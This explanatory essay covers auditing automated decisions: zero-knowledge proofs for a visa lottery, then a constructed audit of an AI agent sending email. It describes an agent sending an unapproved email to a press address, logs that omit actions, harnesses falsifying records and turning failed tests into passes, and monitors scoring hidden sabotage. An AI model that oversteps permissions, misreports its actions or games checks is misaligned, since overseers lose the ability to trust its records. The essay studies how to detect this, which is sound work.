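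> The agency knows a program $P$ that matches $C_P$, an application $x$ that matches $C_x$ and a digit $a$ that matches $C_a$, and $P(x, a, 6)$ = "not selected".

In outline, the agency's software converts the run of the program into a large set of equations that can all be true only if the computer carried out every step correctly. The proof shows that the agency has values that satisfy all the equations. Lina's computer can check the proof without learning those values, and a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing.

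Suppose the agency also gives Lina the random number for her own application. She can then confirm that $C_x$ contains what she submitted.

| | Sees | Can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Lina | the commitments, the die roll, her own application, her result and its proof | that the committed program produced her result from her application |
| Agency | everything, including the program, all applications and its secret digit | everything, but it has to convince others |
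| Auditor without special access | all commitments and proofs, and the die roll | that the agency used one program for every entry |
| Auditor with a court order | also the program, the applications and the random numbers | whether the program follows the law |

The real lottery ranks its entrants, so a proof would have to cover the complete list and the cut-off in each region. The same technique can also prove facts about a secret rule without revealing it. For example, a lender could prove that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if their recorded gender had been different.

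### Unlawful rules, false inputs and invented entrants

The State Department could have used all of these techniques in 2011 and still run the faulty draw. It would have committed to the faulty program, and every proof would have passed. Robodebt's administrators could likewise have proved that they averaged everyone's income in the same way. Kroll and colleagues leave it to an oversight body to confirm that the committed code follows the statute.

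An auditor could test the lottery program by changing the die roll from 6 to 8 and running it again. A correct program would select a different entry, but one that ignores the random input, as the 2011 program did, would select the same one. The applicants who complained in 2011 found the fault without access to the code by comparing the winners' application dates. An agency that publishes proofs should therefore also publish statistics about its results.

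A proof doesn't show that the inputs are true either. If an applicant gives a false country of birth, the program may put them in the wrong region, and the proof will confirm that the program processed the false entry correctly. Signatures from outside sources can help, but checking a signature shows who made a statement, not whether it is true, as Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) points out in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*.

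It is also hard to prove that the list of entrants is right. If the agency publishes its commitments to all applications, Lina can look for hers and complain if it is missing. But no applicant can tell whether an entry is invented. If two of the ten entries are fake, there is a 20% chance that one of them wins, and the agency can then give the visa to whomever it likes. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that excluding such entries is technically difficult and refer to methods developed for electronic voting.

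### Secret rules and public rules

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. It isn't necessary because an agency can prove that it followed a rule without publishing it. It isn't sufficient because most people can't read code, experts often fail to predict what it will do, and the published version may not be the one that made the decision. The code that trains a learned model also reveals little about the rule the model ends up with. In some cases, disclosure can do harm. If a tax office publishes the signs it uses to select returns for audit, people who evade tax can avoid showing them. (Lenders make a similar argument about trade secrets in credit scoring.)

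Others, including the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, whom Kroll and colleagues cite, consider the transparency of scoring systems essential. A commitment binds the agency to its rule, but it doesn't help anyone argue that the rule is wrong. Critics of Robodebt could attack income averaging only once they knew or suspected that the department was using it. If the department had published a commitment and a proof for every debt, recipients would have learned that the same rule applied to everybody, but not what the rule was. A court could have ordered the department to reveal the rule, but somebody would first have needed a reason to sue.

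For rules that determine people's legal rights, the case for publication seems stronger than the case for secrecy. The lottery's rule is already public, and the only information that clearly needs protection is the applicants' data. Secrecy is easier to justify where people could evade a published rule, as with tax audits, but even there an independent body should read the rule. Kroll and colleagues say that their methods can be used alongside transparency. An agency can publish its rule and use proofs to show that it applied that rule to data it keeps private.

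### What the proofs cost

Producing a proof takes much longer than making the decision, and the difference is greatest for large models. The following measurements come from separate experiments on versions of the language model Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

| Model and proof system | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7 billion, zkLLM | 388.3 seconds | 2.36 seconds |
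| 7 billion, compiler by Chen and colleagues | about 2,646 seconds per token | – |
| 13 billion, zkLLM | 803 seconds per pass, plus 986 for the commitment | – |

The first row comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and the others from *DiFR* (2025). A token is a word or part of a word, and producing each one takes one pass through the model. A model that returns a single score might need only one pass, so a lender could prove a refusal in under 15 minutes. For a text of 2,000 tokens, *DiFR* cites an estimate of 18 days for the proofs and 23 days for the commitments. The second figure assumes a new commitment for every token. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) explains that a commitment to a model's parameters has to be made only once and can be reused in later audits, so an agency can probably avoid much of the commitment work.

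At 388.3 seconds each, proofs for 15 million petitions would take one machine about 185 years. But a lottery doesn't need a language model. Adding two numbers or sorting a list takes far fewer operations, so the proofs should be much faster to generate. The same applies to a scorecard that adds up a few points.

Researchers are making proofs for large models faster to produce and verify. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof of a few kilobytes for each layer of a model, so many machines can work in parallel. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and claims that proof size and verification time stay constant. This mainly helps applicants and auditors, who verify the proof, since the agency still has to produce it.

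*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also presents a faster method, which takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a model's calculations and 12.44 milliseconds to verify. Its proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. The proof contains some of the model's parameters and intermediate values, which a zero-knowledge proof would hide.

All these proofs concern a model's output in a particular case. *VeriLoRA* (2025) distinguishes them from proofs of how a company trained a model and proofs of the model's test results, such as accuracy or fairness. A lender could use a proof of test results to show a regulator that its secret model met a fairness standard on an agreed set of applicants. The computing time for proofs of training is harder to estimate. *zkLLMPoT* covers models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but it adds up the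 times of individual operations instead of measuring a complete run. On a shared computer, other users' work made the same configuration take up to 70 times as long.

These are laboratory measurements, and the redesigned lottery is only a proposal. Kroll and colleagues left its full technical analysis for elsewhere. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept for AI agents that take risky actions, such as prescribing drugs. If an action depends on a calculation, such as working out a dose, the agent can run approved code and submit a zero-knowledge proof. A separate program checks the proof against the registered fingerprint of code that someone has already audited. In the visa lottery, an audit before the draw could have found the missing randomization, and a proof could then have shown that the audited program produced the result. An agency has to build this in from the start because it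 can't commit to a program after the draw.

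## An AI agent that sends email: testing a claim about every action

A proof in the visa lottery would cover one program and one draw. A firm that lets an AI agent send its email may make a broader claim, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao audits this claim in a constructed case. Nobody ran an agent, and the records are teaching examples, so the case shows how an auditor would reason but not how often agents send unapproved email.

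The agent reads a folder of documents about one legal matter, summarizes them and emails documents to people outside the firm. It keeps its own log. A separate authorization server issues permissions, called grants, and every external email has to pass through a mail gateway.

### Rewriting the claim

The firm's sentence doesn't specify a period, what counts as approval, or which records an auditor should consult. Zhao calls a claim auditable only if someone has fixed four elements before reading any records, and the auditor can obtain those records.

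| Element | Entry for the rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment to an outside address must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before sending |
| Actions and period | all such emails the agent sent from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | agent log (the agent), grant log (the authorization server), delivery log (the mail gateway) |
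| Decision rule | contradicted if the records establish one violation; supported if they show that they cover every email and each one complies; otherwise undecidable |

Fixing these entries in advance stops the firm from redefining "approves" once it has seen the results. But the new claim is narrower than the original sentence, and a client who had read only the original might expect more. The new claim leaves out emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential paragraph into one without affecting the verdict. One grant may also list several documents for the same recipient, which lets a person approve a batch with one decision.

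### Five states of the evidence

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | the agent's configuration only | March claim undecidable |
| B | three logs agree on email tx-19 | this email complies |
| C | tx-23 has a confirmation in the chat interface but no grant | this email violates P-7; March claim contradicted |
| D | the grant log for tx-31 is lost | undecidable for this email |
| E | the gateway shows a fourth email that the agent log lacks | undecidable for this email |

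The configuration in state A lets the agent email any address, although the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. It also includes an approval step. An auditor can criticize the lack of address restrictions, but the configuration contains no emails and can't show whether anyone used the approval step in March.

In state B, the authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 on 4 March that a user had approved a grant. The agent logged the email three seconds later, and the gateway logged its delivery one second after that. The recipient and the attachment's fingerprint match in all three logs, and the gateway computed its fingerprint itself. This match covers only one email. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in March too.

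The agent sent tx-23 to a press address on 6 March. According to the agent's log, a user confirmed the email in the chat interface, but the entry doesn't include a grant. The server's log is complete for the period when someone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers the email. This violation makes the March claim false, no matter how many other emails comply. The verdict depends on the wording of P-7, since a policy that accepted confirmation in the chat interface might have permitted the email.

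For tx-31, the agent's entry names no grant and lacks the identifier that links entries across the logs. A storage migration also destroyed the server's log for that hour. A person may have approved the email, so the missing records don't establish a violation. The firm's failure to keep the log is a separate finding. If the lost hour had come before tx-23, the verdict on that email might also be different, because a grant from that hour could have covered it.

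In state E, the agent's log is signed and passes every integrity test. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server holds no grant for the fourth email, so if the agent sent it, the agent violated P-7. The auditor can't tell whether it did without another record that identifies the sender, such as a gateway entry identifying the program that connected.

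### A missing field

State D leaves one email open because of a lost entry. A field that the software never stores does more damage, as with the lender whose database had no column for approvals. Nian and colleagues write $F_\pi$ for the fields that a policy $\pi$ needs and $\hat F(s)$ for the fields that the log preserves about a step $s$. They treat the policy as decidable only if

$$F_\pi \subseteq \bigcup_{s \in S_\pi} \hat F(s),$$

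where $S_\pi$ contains every step whose record could help to decide it, including approvals. If a needed field is missing from the records of all these steps, it is also missing from their union, so the condition fails and the verdict is undecidable.

If no software stores the fingerprints of attachments, the auditor can't establish that any email complied with P-7. But the auditor may still be able to prove a violation, so the condition is slightly too strict. For example, if every grant names the outside lawyer and the agent emails a newspaper, the email violates P-7 whatever the attachment was. The three-valued logs in the hospital case allow this verdict, because one false condition can settle whether a rule was followed even when others are unknown.

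Nian and colleagues also measure how many actions a log contains separately from how much it records about each. If an audit needs the time, recipient, attachment and grant of each email, a log that stores only the time of every email contains 100% of the actions but 25% of the required fields, and a vendor could advertise the 100% without mentioning the missing fields.

### Security flaws, delays and lost logs

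Nian and colleagues used tools they had developed to collect evidence on whether existing agents could support such audits. They acknowledge that they have not combined these tools in a complete audit of one system.

A tool that searches source code for security flaws without running it reported 617 findings in six open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned functions that accept input from a language model without validating it. The researchers argue that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to keep trustworthy records, but the scan didn't measure the records directly. Some findings may be false positives, since only 134 were in the highest confidence tier. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an AI assistant, automated triage dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because they reflected deliberate design choices.

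The 8.3-millisecond delay mentioned in the opening section comes from a second tool, Aegis. Aegis intercepts each action before it runs, scans the details, applies the policies, and allows the action, blocks it or holds it for a person. The delay is the median of 1,000 consecutive interceptions, and 99% took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically needs 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is negligible unless the action has to wait for a person. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. It also signs a record of each action, but the record doesn't contain the full chain of people and agents who delegated the task.

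The recovery experiments dealt with lost logs. As several agents write a joint text, the third tool uses a secret key to subtly influence their word choices. An auditor with the key can later estimate which agent wrote each passage. With four to six agents, the tool attributed about 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. These estimates could give an investigator a lead, but they can't recover an approval that left no trace in the text.

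### Hash chains and signatures

An auditor who does have a log needs to know whether anyone has changed it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization system for AI agents, uses a typical hash chain. If $e_i$ is the content of entry number $i$, its fingerprint is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, i, e_i),$$

where $H$ is the same kind of function as in the visa lottery's commitments. The chain works as follows:

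1. The software gives each new entry the next number.
2. It computes the entry's fingerprint from the previous fingerprint, the number and the content.
3. It stores the fingerprint with the entry and uses it again for the next one.
4. An auditor later recomputes all the fingerprints from the beginning and looks for the first mismatch.

Suppose a log has three entries and someone changes the recipient in the second. The recomputed $h_2$ no longer matches the stored one. If the forger also replaces $h_2$, the change is still detectable because entry 3 contains the old $h_2$. But a forger who controls the whole log can recompute both $h_2$ and $h_3$ and produce a valid chain. This can be detected only if someone else holds a copy of the original $h_3$.

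The forger could also delete the third entry. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI agents that design genomes, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. An outsider should therefore keep the number of entries along with the latest fingerprint.

A digital signature shows who vouches for the log. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the latest fingerprint, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that value. If the log changes afterwards, the old signature no longer matches it. The signature protects against a forger who lacks the secret key, but a firm that holds its own key can rewrite the log and sign it again.

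*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reduces this risk by regularly publishing a fingerprint of recent entries on a public blockchain. Like the commitment in the visa lottery, the fingerprint binds the firm to the data without revealing it. The cost was $2.30 for 100,000 events in batches of 100, and the system added a median of 48 microseconds per event. On synthetic workloads, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and conflicting version of the log. Someone who takes over the computer can still write false new entries, and entries remain vulnerable until their fingerprint is published.

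### An email that never reached the log

All these methods work only on actions that have been logged. Suppose the agent sends emails a, b and c, but logs only a and b. The entries are numbered 1 and 2, their fingerprints match, and the firm signs the log. The log would be identical if the agent had never sent c.

Zhao proves this by comparing two versions of March with the same agent log. In one, the agent sent only a and b, both with grants, so the claim is true. In the other, it also sent c without a grant, so the claim is false. An auditor who reads only the agent's log must reach the same verdict in both, so the only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable". Outside copies of the fingerprints don't help, because they cover the same two entries.

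In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a harness, the software that runs an agent and usually writes its record. They added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness falsify its record during 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the language model, and in the other 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

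Such gaps also occur without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, accepts only one action per reply. When the model requested several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies rejected for this or one other reason left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model, though each record looked complete.

Careful reading doesn't solve the problem either. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records and gave language models both versions. One model flagged 49% of the altered records as altered, along with 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Human readers in groups of three, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

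### A second record that the agent does not write

State E revealed a missing entry because the gateway kept its own log. When an auditor compares two such logs, an email logged only by the gateway may indicate a missing entry in the agent's log, and one logged only by the agent may never have been sent.

Dai and colleagues automated this comparison. A separate program recorded all messages between the harness and the language model, along with the programs the harness started and the files it changed. In one test, they finalized the comparison rules before creating the records. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They also discovered SWE-agent's missing replies this way.

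They found no comparable record in use. Of 16 agent frameworks, 13 kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept only a log that the framework itself had written. A language model made these judgments from the source code, and a second model agreed on 15 of the 16.

A second record covers only the actions that pass through the system that keeps it. If the agent uploads a document through a web form, the upload won't appear in the mail gateway's record. The firm can block other routes, but the auditor then has to verify that they are blocked. The auditor also can't tell from the gateway's record who approved an email, which is why Zhao's case needs the authorization server too.

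The second writer must also be independent. Dai and colleagues made a harness change failed test results to passes before the language model saw them. The message log contained the false results, but the separate program log showed that the tests had failed, which exposed all 11 cases. An operator who controls both logs could falsify them together, so the researchers obtained the model provider's copies of 708 exchanges, all of which matched. In Zhao's case, the identity team exports the grant log and the IT department exports the delivery log. Both work for the firm, so an auditor who suspects its management would want at least one record from outside.

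### Checking a summary against new policies

A firm with complete records may still have thousands of long transcripts to check whenever it adopts a new policy. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, had a language model read each transcript once and write a ledger, a factual summary of the agent's actions. The model wasn't told which policies would apply. A second model, the reader, later received the ledger and one policy, but not the transcript, and scored how likely a violation was.

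The researchers used 900 transcripts from three collections of agent tasks. SHADE-Arena contains office tasks in which half the agents also completed a hidden harmful task, and τ-bench contains customer service tasks. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC (called AUROC in the section on Amazon's service), which here measures how well transcripts with a violation are ranked above those without. The table compares the results of giving the same reader model different records.

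| Record given to the reader | One forbidden action, SHADE-Arena | Several facts combined, SHADE-Arena | One forbidden action, τ-bench | Sabotage in computer-use tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Narrative ledger | 0.889 | 0.777 | 0.938 | 0.770 |
| Full log of actions and results | 0.862 | 0.678 | 0.910 | 0.865 |
| Ledger and full log | 0.886 | 0.691 | 0.911 | 0.878 |
| Full transcript | 0.884 | 0.703 | 0.830 | 0.896 |

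One of the combined policies resembles the email case, since it forbids email to anyone whose address the user never mentioned. A model using the ledger scored 0.840 on this policy. With the full transcript, the same model scored 0.591 and a larger model scored 0.630. A short summary can apparently help a reader find the relevant recipient. Checking a SHADE-Arena transcript against eight policies with the ledger also took about a fifth as many tokens as rereading the transcript for each policy, including the tokens used to write the ledger. For a single policy, rereading uses fewer tokens.

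A fixed script that lists each action with its recipients and amounts did even better on single actions in τ-bench, scoring 0.963. This comparison favours the script because the version of the transcripts given to the models omitted the actions in half the cases. The script's list leaves out the user's messages, and it scored only 0.496 on policies that combine several facts.

Ledgers failed when they left out the evidence. One type of ledger merged ten purchases into a single line and lost an amount needed to check a spending policy. Others didn't specify whether the agent or the user had acted. In computer-use tasks, the evidence was often in long files that the summary shortened. An omission affects every later check, so Nagarajan and colleagues advise keeping the original transcripts.

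The scores aren't accurate enough to support a claim about every action. With at most 10% false alarms, the ledger reader caught 60% of the violations of combined policies in SHADE-Arena. For the main tests, a script determined the correct answers from the tools' results, so a program written for each policy might have matched or beaten the reader. The study didn't include that comparison.

### Six questions for a decision record

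A record can also store the options that the software rejected. *Brain API* tests such decision records with rules from Gatekeeper, a public library of policies for Kubernetes, which runs software across many computers. Each of ten policies came with one permitted and one prohibited configuration. The prototype received both as options and chose the permitted one in all 20 trials, two for each policy.

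| Question | Decision record | Ordinary admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | yes | yes |
| Which option did it use? | yes | no |
| What else did it consider? | yes | no |
| Why did it reject each alternative? | yes | yes |
| Was a permitted alternative available? | yes | no |
| Can an auditor derive the decision again? | yes | no |

These are the six audit questions mentioned in the opening section. Alexander Chernov, the paper's only author, chose them and built the prototype. The verdicts on the configurations came from the Gatekeeper library, so that part of the test is more independent. The prototype agreed with the library in all 42 cases Chernov could encode and evaluate, but its rule language could express only 28 of the 49 policies.

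The decision record would have scored lower with a different list of questions. It doesn't store the circumstances at the time of the decision, such as the region or cost limit, although the paper's definition of a decision record includes them. For the March claim, an auditor would also ask who approved each email and whether the collection contains every decision. Neither question is on the list, so a perfect score is weak evidence that an auditor could settle that claim with such records.

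### Rules about structure and rules about meaning

P-7 is a structural policy because a program can check it by comparing recipients, fingerprints and times. Nian and colleagues contrast such policies with semantic ones, such as a rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. An email that complies with P-7 can still break this rule.

The semantic rule can't be checked mechanically, even when the full text is stored. A search for names would miss "the only heart surgeon on the island", and whether that phrase identifies someone depends on facts outside the email. A language model can classify the email, but the auditor then has to judge the classification. When Nagarajan and colleagues tested two policies about content, including one on private information, they needed two language models to label the correct answers and people to settle the models' disagreements.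 The ledger's AUC was 0.127 lower than the full transcript's.

As in the hospital case, a firm can replace part of such a judgment with something a program can check. It could require a lawyer to clear each document and let the agent attach only files whose fingerprints are on the cleared list. A program can enforce the list, and an auditor can check it. The lawyer still has to judge whether the documents identify anyone, and the list doesn't cover what the agent writes in the body of the email.

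### What a logged approval shows

A chat confirmation like the one for tx-23 shows only that someone pressed a button under a given account, and the agent's own software wrote the entry. A grant is better evidence because a separate server records that the account holder approved a particular recipient and attachment. Neither shows that the person opened the attachment or knew who the recipient was.

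The design of an approval prompt can greatly affect how many unsafe requests people approve. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 29 of 120 with one that explained the consequences. Most of the improvement came from the additional information. When participants saw the same facts as a chronological log, they approved 39 of 120, and the difference between 39 and 29 could be due to chance. The prompt that explained the consequences also slightly reduced approvals of legitimate requests, from 91.7% to 85.8%. A log that records only "approved" would not show how the request was presented.

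People may also stop reading what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do (some reports had both problems). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue instead of trust.

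Bindschaedler and colleagues store the prompt, the approver's identity and the time with each approval. An auditor can at least judge whether the prompt contained enough information for a sensible decision. Zhao recommends approving a limited batch of actions through the authorization server, because asking people to approve every action may encourage them to accept automatically, but one careless approval then covers more emails.

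### The agent's written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a firm might offer this text as evidence of why an email went out. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action the model proposed and exclude the reasoning. They note that its form varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that providers may prohibit customers from storing it.

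Even an authentic copy proves only that the model produced those words. Dai and colleagues therefore treat an agent's own statements as narration, separate from independently corroborated evidence. The language models they tested often failed to make this distinction. They labelled too many cited passages as corroborated, overstating the share by 18 to 55 percentage points. In all 14 runs with an invented sentence, one model quoted that sentence as the agent's own report when asked what had happened. It expressed suspicion only when asked directly whether the record was faithful.

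Written reasoning can still help an investigator decide where to look. Suppose that before sending tx-23, the agent wrote that it was allowed to proceed because the user had confirmed the email. The auditor can look for the confirmation and will find it in the agent's log. To test whether the confirmation caused the agent to send the email, someone would have to rerun the agent several times with the confirmation and several times without it, because the agent's output can vary. The result might help the firm fix the agent, but tx-23 would still violate P-7, which requires a grant.
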